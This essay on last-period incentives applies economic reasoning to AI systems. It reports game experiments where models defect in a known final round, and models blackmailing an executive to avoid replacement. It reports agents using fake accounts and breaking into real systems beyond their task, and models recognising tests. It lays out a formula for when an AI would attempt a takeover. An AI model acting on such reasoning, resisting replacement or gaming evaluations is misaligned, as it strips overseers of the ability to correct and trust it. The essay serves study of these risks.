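A business owner who plans to sell has a reason to stay honest even without future customers, because a good reputation raises the sale price. Suppose the mechanic can sell his garage for 60 more than the value of its tools and building if its reputation is intact, and cheating in his last period would bring him an extra 20. If there is a 50% chance that the buyer hears about the cheating before the sale, the expected loss is 30 and he stays honest. If the chance is 25%, the expected loss is 15 and he cheats. The prospect of a sale protects customers only from cheating that is likely to be discovered before the sale. A surgeon whose reputation is personal cannot sell it to her successor, so her patients don't get this protection.

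### What must remain after the last act

Deferred pay, later posts and the sale price of a business name can substitute for a future only if someone is still there after the agent's last act, detects any wrongdoing and still holds something the agent values. The same is true of performance pay until the employer has made the last payment.

A weakness in one condition reduces the effect of the others, and if any of the three is certain to fail, no pension is large enough to deter theft. Suppose a firm holds a $100,000 pension for an employee who could steal $20,000, with a 25% chance of detection. His expected loss from stealing is $25,000, so he stays honest. If there is also a 30% chance that the firm will collapse and the pension with it, whatever he does, his expected loss falls to $17,500. That is less than the $20,000 he would gain, so he steals.

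On the drug market Evolution, only the third condition failed. The users soon realised that the operators had robbed them, but held nothing the operators still wanted.

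## Experiments on language models told that the end is near

Researchers can put a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a last period even though it has no career. They write in its instructions that a game has ten rounds and that this is the tenth. They can then run the same game again with a different ending, which nobody can do with a governor or a chief executive.

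Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma. In others, the model works as an office assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it.

### Ten rounds with a known end

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator earned nothing. The models read that their options were L and R and that their final reward would be the total number of points. Before each choice, the model received the history of the game and the round number, and it had to answer with a single letter.

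Each model played one game against every other model and one against a copy of itself. When the instructions gave the length as "at least 10 rounds", all five models cooperated throughout. When the length was exactly ten rounds, four still did, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game. It scored 32 points against each of the other models, which scored 27. Both would have scored 30 if GPT-5 had cooperated to the end. Against its own copy it scored only 28, because both copies defected in the last round.

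The other four models could have gained by defecting in round ten, whatever their partner did. When Pal and colleagues described a one-round game and stated that there would be no further interaction, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in all 50 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro defected in 42, and Llama always cooperated. Claude and GPT-4o may therefore have overlooked the ending in the longer game, where they had to work it out from the round number. They may also have treated a stranger differently from a partner who had cooperated nine times.

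### Newer models against scripted opponents

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models, including several newer ones. The instructions again stated the number of rounds, and the model could explain its choice. The nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, up to 13 in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of these strategies, such as tit-for-tat, cooperate with a player who cooperates. Others always defect, choose at random or do the opposite of the model's last move.

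The table shows how often some of these models cooperated. The figures combine four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and other games, such as contributing to a common fund. One of the four versions has the same payoffs as in the study by Pal and colleagues. The last two columns cover all rounds.

| Model | Round 9 | Round 10 | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
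| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8% | 56.3% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 58.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |

According to Affonso, human cooperation in a known last round is typically between 10% and 20%, though several of the laboratory games with students had lower rates. The Gemini models and GPT-4.1 ended below that range, and the Claude models ended above it, three of them by a wide margin.

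Many of Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had already defected by round ten, and it almost never cooperated with an opponent that had just defected, so its 57% cooperation rate in that round does not imply a 43% chance of betraying a faithful partner. In the rest of the game, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after one defected. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round nine and it followed the same habits, it would cooperate 0.59 × 92.8% + 0.41 × 4.5% ≈ 57% of the time in round ten. The figure is therefore what one would expect from a model that keeps rewarding cooperation and punishing defection as if the game were not about to end. The last-round rate against opponents that had cooperated until then would better measure how often it betrays a faithful partner.

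Gemini 3 Pro's 0% cooperation rate is easier to interpret. One of the scripted opponents cooperates in every round, so Gemini 3 Pro must have defected against it without provocation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also seems to have reacted to the ending, because its cooperation rate almost halved between round nine and round ten, and earlier defections would have lowered both figures, not just the second.

These samples are small because each of these models met each opponent only once per game. Claude Opus 4.6's results in rounds nine and ten differ by only one game out of 72. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten, a change far too large to be due to chance.

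### Honest or not thinking ahead

Affonso suggests that the most cooperative Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, since their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Gemini 3's explanations refer to trust and reputation until round nine, then to strategy and defection. Affonso compares this to the reputation-building player in Kreps and colleagues' model, who earns trust to exploit it at the end.

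But Affonso also warns that the cooperative models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to these choices. A model that cooperates from intrinsic motivation makes the same moves as one that has not thought about the ending, but only the second would start to defect if it became a better reasoner.

Some evidence suggests that models can apply last-period reasoning but do so selectively. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models wrote complete strategies for four-player, seven-round games, some meant to serve the player who used them and others to serve the group. Every model's selfish strategies almost always defected in the final round, on the grounds that there was no future cooperation left to encourage. Among the strategies meant to serve the group, only Gemini's showed a strong tendency to do this, and only in two of the games.

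Smaller models may not reason backward from a known last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the largest model tested, with 32 billion adjustable parameters, cooperated more when the end was random than when it was fixed. But it did not change its behaviour as the fixed end approached, and none of the models carried out backward induction. The largest model seems to have associated an open-ended game with cooperation without working out what the last round implied for the earlier ones.

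Models that are not especially advanced have also defected at the end. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes a Qwen model that contributed nothing to a common fund in round ten because no cooperation or punishment could follow. This pattern was common in the experiment. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation among three players also collapsed in the final rounds of a ten-round game. In a group, a model may predict that at least one other player will defect, which could make it less likely to keep contributing.

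Even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro took only the first step of backward induction, but a player facing tit-for-tat has no reason to go further. Under the payoffs that Pal and colleagues used, defecting only in round ten earns 32 points against tit-for-tat, while defecting in rounds nine and ten earns 30. Gemini 3 Pro's usual pattern of defecting only in the last round was therefore the best plan for a mechanic whose customers do not think ahead. The models might have defected in round nine against an opponent that expected a betrayal in round ten, but experiments with scripted opponents cannot test this.

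### When the last round is uncertain

A random ending tests more precisely whether a model responds to the value of the future. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but the game ends after each round with probability w and the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again. Always cooperating earns an average of 3/w points. Always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 5 + (1 − w)/w. The two are equal when w is 50%, so a player facing this partner earns more on average by cooperating when w is below 50% and by defecting when it is above.

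In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with these payoffs on both sides of the threshold. Models and ten classic strategies played one another, and those that scored well gained more copies in the next phase. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time when the chance of ending was 10%, 77% when it was 25% and 2% when it was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time at the same three levels, so it cooperated most when cooperation was no longer advantageous. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from two copies to 16 of the 24 players, and GPT-4o-mini died out.

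Gemini's written reasons often mentioned the horizon, and its behaviour changed in the direction the theory predicts. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as the weaker strategies disappeared. Some of Gemini's defections were therefore reactions to opponents that had become hostile as a group.

Pal and colleagues asked models for single decisions in games whose chance of ending ranged from 1% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the first round in 49 of 50 trials at 1% and in fewer than half at 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in the first round every time. This was not in itself a mistake, because defecting would not have earned a higher payoff at any of these levels against a partner who never forgives.

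Wording can affect cooperation more than the odds of another round do. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's comparison of fixed and random endings with six language models and told each one to imagine it was a student at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used the less favourable of Dal Bó's two sets of payoffs. The table gives cooperation rates over all rounds.

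| Player | Exactly one round | 0% chance of another | Exactly four rounds | 75% chance of another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó's students | 10% | 9% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 100% | 31% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 63% | 41% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 21% | 14% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

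A game with exactly one round is the same as a game with no chance of a second round, and the students treated the two alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, cooperated in 38% of games when told there was exactly one round and in all of them when told there was no chance of a second. Zheng and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning a possible future can make models cooperate. Raising the chance of another round from 50% to 75% left the models' average cooperation rate at about 38%, while the students' rate rose from 27% to 38%.

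The models cooperated more on average when the end was random, as people do, but only because of the two Claude models. The other four cooperated about 18% of the time in games of exactly four rounds and about 14% when there was a 75% chance of another round. *CoopEval* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.2, found that giving players information about each other's past worked better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

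In most of these studies, the ending also affects the earlier rounds, so the models reach the last decision with different histories. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, avoided this by writing the history themselves and giving the same one to small open models in both conditions. They described round 41 either as the last or as having a 99% chance of another after it. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated 61% of the time when the round was final and 64% otherwise. In a game about restraint in using a shared resource, the rates were 44% and 59%.

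Results from the shared-resource game also suggest that training makes models respond more strongly to the prospect of another round. Liu and colleagues tested each family of models at three stages of training. The prospect of another round raised restraint by 6 percentage points in models that had only learned to predict text, by 14 points after training on examples of good answers, and by 25 points after further training on preferences or rewards. The pattern did not hold in every game. In the common-fund game, the fully trained models contributed slightly less when more rounds were likely.

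A last-period test also fails if the players do not know which period is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects this error in its own first version, which compared the models' behaviour with what backward induction predicts for a game of known length, although nobody had told the models when the game would end. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15, but without that information the result was not evidence of the striking departure from theory it had seemed to show.

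### Threatened with replacement

In all these games, the end comes whatever the model does. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have also studied endings that a model could try to prevent. Such a model still has a future to protect, like Berck and Lipow's manager, who gambles to save his job.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email and is told to promote American industrial competitiveness. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

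Lynch and colleagues then varied the motive. No model blackmailed anyone when the company had no plan to replace it and the company's goals matched its instructions. Many models did resort to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even if the new model would pursue the same goal. In an earlier version of the test, which Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, that model blackmailed the engineer responsible in 84% of runs, even though its replacement shared its values. In a second scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor without any threat of replacement, because their employer's new direction conflicted with their goals.

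Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was probably a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap makes it hard to argue that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction.

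The scenarios were also built to leave few alternatives. The affair and the shutdown appear in the same small set of messages, and the model can reach nobody else in time. A real assistant would have many other emails to read and could raise an objection with someone. The 96% figure therefore shows what a model may do when blackmail is the most obvious way out, but is little evidence of how often such situations arise.

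Anthropic has reported rates at or near zero on these scenarios for the models it has released since autumn 2025. The scenarios had been public for months by then, and a developer can train a model to handle a known type of scenario. A low rate on a new kind of threat would be stronger evidence.

### Keeping retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so keeping them lets the company run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expressed, though it did not promise to act on them. One of its stated reasons was that models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

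Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole procedure. Anthropic kept it available to paying users. It also gave the model a blog after the model expressed interest in continuing to share its reflections.

This arrangement differs from the deferred pay that Becker and Stigler proposed, which deters misconduct because workers can forfeit it. Anthropic keeps the weights regardless of how the model has behaved, so the model has nothing to forfeit. The promise could reduce a model's reason to resist retirement, but it gives the model no new reason to work honestly until then.

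The promise can help only if the model knows of it and believes it. Like a pension, it can be kept only if the company survives. It also addresses only a wish to go on existing. The email assistant in the blackmail scenario had instructions to promote American industry, which it could not do while its weights were in storage.

### Worthless points and familiar games

The models played for points they could not spend and faced no consequences for scoring badly, whereas Dal Bó's students played for money. A model that cooperates in round ten gives up only two points, so we can't infer what it would do if the gain from defecting were large enough to affect a goal it had been instructed to achieve.

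The prisoner's dilemma is also one of the most discussed games in the social sciences, and models learn from text that includes those discussions. Defection or cooperation in the last round may therefore result from calculation or from recall of those discussions. The neutral labels that Pal and colleagues and Affonso used make the game harder to recognise, but a model could still recognise it from its well-known payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

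Small changes in the instructions can reverse the results. In games of unspecified length, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o always cooperated in the first round. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", both defected in all 50 trials. A business that tells its assistant to get the best possible price may be adding a similar sentence without thinking about the ending.

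Results also go out of date quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated to the end in Pal and colleagues' games, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, never did so in Affonso's. The prompts and opponents differed, which may explain some of the change, but Affonso also found large shifts between models under similar conditions. Overall cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8% to 57% across Google's Flash models. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and their successors could behave differently.

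The most useful comparisons keep the model the same and change only the ending. GPT-5 behaved differently when told that a prisoner's dilemma would last "at least 10 rounds" than when told it would last exactly ten, which is good evidence that a known end alone can change a model's conduct. It is much weaker evidence about expert work, because both players in a prisoner's dilemma can cheat and each immediately sees what the other did. A closer test would give a model work that its client cannot fully check, such as a long audit, and vary only whether the client is likely to return.

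## An AI system facing one decisive, unrepeated action

If a model cheated its client at the end of a long audit, its developer could still retrain it or shut it down the next day. Some researchers worry about a system capable enough to prevent both. Such a system could take a decisive action, which, if it succeeded, would leave nobody able to punish or correct the system. An example is seizing control from the people who could switch it off.

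No AI system has ever faced a single decisive, unrepeated action, so there are no records of how one behaves. Evidence about how human experts behave in their last periods may help, but only as far as the two cases are alike.

### Whether an AI agent has a reputation to lose

The end of a career weakens an expert's restraint only if some of that restraint came from concern for reputation. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot restrain language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or managing investments. The paper lists eight conditions that must hold for reputation to work, and the table applies them to the mechanic.

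| Condition | What it means for a mechanic |
|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The garage that earned the reviews will repair the next car |
| Behavioural continuity | Good repairs last year make good repairs this year more likely |
| Iteration | He expects to have more customers |
| Memory | He and his customers remember past repairs |
| Observability | Other people can find out how a repair went |
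| Sanction sensitivity | Losing customers hurts him |
| Costly identity | He cannot cheaply reopen under another name |
| Social learning | Other mechanics see him lose business and take note |

Hu and colleagues give four reasons why language-model agents fall short. An agent's owner can change any of its parts, including its model, instructions, tools and stored memory, and the agent may then behave quite differently under the same name. New instructions alone can give it a different character. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so a bad review does not change them. Anyone can also copy an agent or discard it at almost no cost.

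They compare the result to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which one person has several distinct identities. The score is recorded under one name, but the identity that takes out a loan may not be the one that repaid the previous loan.

If Hu and colleagues are right, such an agent has no last-period problem because it had little to lose in earlier periods either, like a seller who can easily reopen under a new name.

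The argument is most convincing for agents that deal with strangers online, who cannot check what is behind the name. It is weaker for a well-known model with millions of users, because the developer usually keeps the same weights in service for months and can retrain or withdraw the model if customers leave over its bad behavior.

Hu and colleagues also hold that exclusion has to hurt to work as a sanction, and cite evidence that it activates a brain region involved in physical pain. Reputation doesn't require pain. Klein and Leffler assume only that managers prefer more money to less. An agent whose goal depended on people's trust would have a reason to protect its record, whether or not it felt anything. GPT-5 had no body to feel pain in, yet it cooperated until the known last round of a game and then defected.

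### Past training and future trust

Training resembles a reputation mechanism in that bad answers have consequences, but those consequences come before the model starts work. Developers score the model's answers during training and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A mechanic who had to redo every careless repair as an apprentice may work carefully out of habit until the day he retires, unlike one who is careful only to keep his customers.

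A model's good behaviour in training fits either explanation. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2022) points out that training a system to earn a reward does not generally make it want the reward. He adds that a sufficiently capable system might score well whatever it wanted, because scoring well would preserve its influence over the world.

A system that behaved well for this second reason would have a last-period problem even if it didn't care about its users' reviews. The developer would take the place of the mechanic's customers, and the system would have a reason to behave well only while the developer could still change it.

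### When a decisive action would pay

A term-limited governor's last term ends on the same date whatever she does, but an AI system taking a decisive action would create its own last period, because success would remove the people who could have punished it. The operators of the drug market Evolution came close to this when they vanished with their customers' money, but they still had to fear the police.

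Suppose a self-interested agent can either go on cooperating, which is worth V to it, or attempt a decisive action. Success is worth G and failure is worth F. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worth pG + (1 − p)F on average. The agent acts when this exceeds V, which means when

p > (V − F)/(G − F)

If F = 0, V = 10 and success is worth 100, the agent acts once its chance of success exceeds 10%. If success is worth only 12, it needs a chance above 83%. An agent that gets most of what it wants by cooperating is therefore much less dangerous than one with a lot to gain. If success is worth less than 10, perhaps because the agent wants people to stay in charge, it will not act even when it is certain to succeed.

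Harsher punishment does little to deter an agent that expects to win, since only failed attempts are punished. With G = 100 and V = 10, an agent with a 90% chance of success would hold back only if failure were worth less than −800. At 99%, the threshold falls to −8,900. Becker and Stigler's bond has the same weakness when officials are unlikely to be caught. Deferred pay would not help either, since nobody could withhold it once the action had succeeded.

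The value of cooperating, V, depends on how long the agent expects to stay in service. Suppose it learns that its developer will soon replace it with a system that has different aims, and V falls from 10 to 2. The threshold chance of success for making an attempt drops from 10% to 2% if success is worth 100, and from 83% to 17% if it is worth 12. An agent with a 5% chance of success and 100 to gain would have waited before learning this, but now it makes the attempt. The attempt has a 95% chance of failing, and the developer will probably find out about it.

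If failure leads only to the replacement that was coming anyway, F equals V and the threshold is zero, so any chance of success is worth taking. The models that used blackmail when threatened with replacement may have been in a similar position, although blackmail could not have permanently stopped people from correcting them.

V also includes the value of a better opportunity later. Suppose success is worth 100 to the agent, and its chance of succeeding is 8% today but will be 50% next year. Ignoring what it gains from cooperating in the meantime, waiting is worth 50 and acting now is worth 8, so it waits. If there is a 90% chance that the developer will replace it before then, waiting is worth only 5, so it acts today. The market operator who stayed honest while deposits were growing faced the same choice.

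Frequent replacement could therefore expose an agent's hidden intentions while it is still likely to fail. This is dangerous, because an attempt with an 8% chance sometimes succeeds. The calculation also assumes that the agent judges its chances correctly. An agent that overestimates them will act too early and give people a warning, while one that underestimates them may never act.

### One system or many

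The formula leaves out other agents. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage" when they could take control from humanity if they tried, and he distinguishes four situations in which this is the case.

| Who could take control | What it would take | How hard the situation is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| One system by itself | That system makes the attempt | Avoidable if no system gets far ahead of everyone else |
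| Several systems together | They can coordinate, and all choose to | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Many systems acting separately within a short time | They make similar choices at about the same time, for example during a war | Harder still, because preventing communication does not rule it out |
| Many systems acting separately over a long time | They make similar choices, and people fail to correct the earlier ones | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to respond |

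When systems have to act together, each one's chance of success depends on the others, and those that refuse to join may punish those that try. Suppose a system needs nine others, and each has a 90% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all nine join is 39%. A system with a lot to gain would still act, since its threshold is 10%, but one with little to gain would not, since its threshold is 83%. If the nine are copies of one model and tend to make the same choice, the chance that all join could be close to 90%, and both kinds of system would act. Having many AI systems therefore offers less protection than it seems to if most of them are copies.

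AI systems that act separately over a long time may never face a last period. One might escape its developer's control in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere six months later. People could punish or correct each one, and humanity would lose control only if these responses failed often enough. Last-period reasoning adds little here because no single act puts a system beyond punishment.

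### The King Lear problem

Researchers who study term limits can look at how hundreds of officials behaved in their last terms. To predict how an AI system will act in a single decisive case, people have only its earlier conduct, which can be poor evidence. In the hiring example, a mechanic who had given 90 periods of perfect service was no more likely to be honest than on the first day.

Holden Karnofsky calls this difficulty the King Lear problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes. Shakespeare's king divides his realm between two daughters who flatter him while he still controls their inheritance. Once they have power and he has none, they treat him with contempt. Similarly, developers observe an AI system while they can still modify it or shut it down, but they need to know how it will behave when they can't.

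Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen's diesel engines, which turned on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators uncovered the deception by testing cars on the road and by working out how the software operated. Developers can't use the first method for a decisive action, because nobody can safely give a system a real chance to overpower humanity and see what it does. They may not be able to use the second either, since they understand little of what happens inside their models.

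In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) calculate what a clean record is worth under different assumptions. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and then uses it for 10,000 real tasks. At the start, there is a 50% chance the assistant is misaligned, which here means it prefers to write code with security flaws.

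If a misaligned assistant wrote flawed code 1% of the time, in tests and real tasks alike, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests. If the assistant passed them all, the odds that it is misaligned would be below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real tasks, it can write good code in every test and flawed code afterwards. The chance that the assistant is misaligned then stays at 50%, however many tests it passes.

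Tests regain much of their value if the assistant cannot tell them from real tasks. Suppose a misaligned assistant gains only from flaws in real tasks. Its best plan is to write flawed code in about one of every 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing all the tests. A clean record then lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%. Under this plan, the assistant also behaves well in most real tasks and inserts only about ten flaws.

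Testers can make a coding test look just like a real coding task. Faking a chance to take control of the world is much harder, because the system would have to believe in an opportunity that does not exist. A system capable of taking control is also likely to be good at checking whether it can. Good conduct in ordinary tasks may therefore be evidence of how the system will behave in later ordinary tasks, but little evidence of how it would behave in a decisive one.

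### One chance to be right

The King Lear problem concerns a system that behaves differently once it has power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Christiano was replying to, made a broader argument in 2026 about failures that nobody can undo. His argument applies even if the system has not been waiting for an opportunity to behave differently.

One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which had been on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. Its designers had made the software correctable from Earth so that engineers could fix mistakes. But the update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that would have fixed the error.

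Another example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the chemistry and had learned from earlier probes, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce 11 months in space.

Yudkowsky argues that developers of superintelligent AI are in a worse position. They can experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone if something goes wrong, and must then apply what they learn to systems strong enough to do so. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. He adds that developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood its probes.

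The first attempt at which failure would rule out another is often called the first critical try. Christiano agrees that developers have to get it right, but objects that Yudkowsky often implies they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments. Yudkowsky denies meaning this, so the disagreement is over whether experiments can teach developers enough to get it right.

Christiano gives several reasons to think researchers can learn a lot before an AI system faces a decisive, unrepeated action. They can deliberately create and study small failures, including cases where a system pretends to share its developers' aims. Developers are also likely to keep training their systems as abilities gradually improve, so their methods probably won't have to carry over from weak systems to strong ones in one large jump. A system that hid its abilities while waiting for a chance to act would also do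 badly in training, which favours impressive results.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, added in a comment on Christiano's essay that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes succeed at complex projects, such as the moon landing, on the first attempt by practising where less is at stake.

The threshold formula partly supports Marks's hope. Early attempts should come from systems that expect to be replaced soon, have a great deal to gain, or overestimate their chances. A patient system with accurate judgement would wait, and so give no warning. Such systems would remain after the others were caught, just as a third of the mechanics with clean records in the two-period example were still waiting to cheat.

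Developers have an advantage over the mechanic's customers, who can only take their business elsewhere. When developers catch a system misbehaving, they can look for the cause and change how they train the next one. Finding the cause makes later systems safer, but if developers remove only the behaviour they noticed, later systems will have a better record and may still be dangerous. Christiano shares this worry. Companies can build valuable products without solving the underlying problem, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time.

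Getting through the first critical try does not end the risk of takeover. A decisive action happens only once if it succeeds, but a system that declines one opportunity may have another the next day, and developers will keep building more capable systems. If each of 100 opportunities carried an independent 1% risk of a successful takeover, the chance of at least one would be 63%. Carlsmith adds that people may not recognise the first critical try. They would then be like customers who do not know that a seller has set a closing date.

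### Models that suspect a test

The value of a clean record depends on whether systems can recognise tests, and current models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

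A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models during automated audits for cases where a model treated the situation as a test and this shaped an important choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

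cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model that treats an audit as a test may become more careful, or it may take more risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In both cases, the audit is a poor guide to what the model does when it believes the consequences are real. A model could also notice a test and behave exactly as it would have otherwise, which is what Anthropic says it wants. A high rate of suspicion is therefore a reason to doubt good test results, but it is no evidence that a model is waiting for a chance to misbehave.

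The doubt already affects how experts read the evidence. Anthropic and AISI both found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, behaved more aggressively than the others they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised they were being tested.

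Researchers could compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test and when it does not, as Lynch and colleagues did with their blackmail scenario. This would show whether suspicion affects its conduct in ordinary situations, but not what it would do with a real chance to take control, since any experiment that includes such a chance has to be fictional.

### Systems with no stake in the future

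The formula applies only to an agent that prefers some futures to others and acts on that preference. A model that answers one question and stops may have no aim beyond the answer. If so, it has nothing to gain from a decisive action, and V, G and F are undefined.

But a system can acquire a stake without caring about itself. The email assistant with instructions to promote American industry had a reason to stay in service whether or not it wanted to survive. The stake grows with the length and scope of the task, so the formula fits an agent that manages a project for a year better than one that translates a letter.

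A system may also keep its trained habits in the last period. Aruoba and colleagues estimated that about half of US governors work hard whether or not they can run again, and several Claude models kept rewarding cooperation in the known last round of a game. If a developer has trained a system to respect human control for its own sake, the system has no new reason to stop respecting it when a decisive opportunity comes.

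How well training can produce such a habit is uncertain. Christiano thinks a system is more likely to learn an accurate picture of its surroundings and the consequences of its actions than a general habit of being nice. A system with that picture could work out when being nice is to its advantage. But he also compares training to animal breeding, in which people select for the traits they want. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and obedience would probably be friendly and obedient across the whole present range of human behaviour. The method would plausibly fail only at levels of ability far beyond that range.

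Training can also produce a narrower habit than the developer intended. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to eliminate organisms that copied too quickly, so they measured the copying rate at certain times. The organisms evolved to copy slowly during the measurements and quickly the rest of the time.

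The experimenters had removed the organisms that copied quickly under measurement, and those that remained behaved as if they were hiding, though none of these organisms wanted anything or knew what a test was. The same thing could happen to an AI system if its developers correct only the misbehaviour they can see. Its conduct could then get worse when nobody can correct it, even though it never considered the future or its reputation.

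### Harm without a plan

An AI system can also do serious damage by mistake. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

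*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often argued, invalidly, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It was trying to complete its task, and nothing in the account suggests that it was trying to escape control or take advantage of a last chance.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to conceal their actions.

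An expert in a last period cheats because the consequences will no longer reach him, whereas these models may have acted badly because they thought there were no real consequences for anyone. If so, neither a longer horizon nor a deferred reward such as a pension would have helped.

But the mistaken belief may not be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its talk of simulation may sometimes have been an excuse to continue the task. They found similar behaviour in models from other developers, and they advise evaluators to take such attacks seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

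A more capable system with the same fault could take a decisive action while believing it was completing an exercise, and people would still get no second attempt. The system would not have compared payoffs or waited for an opportunity, so neither its expected time in service nor the penalty for failure would have affected its choice.
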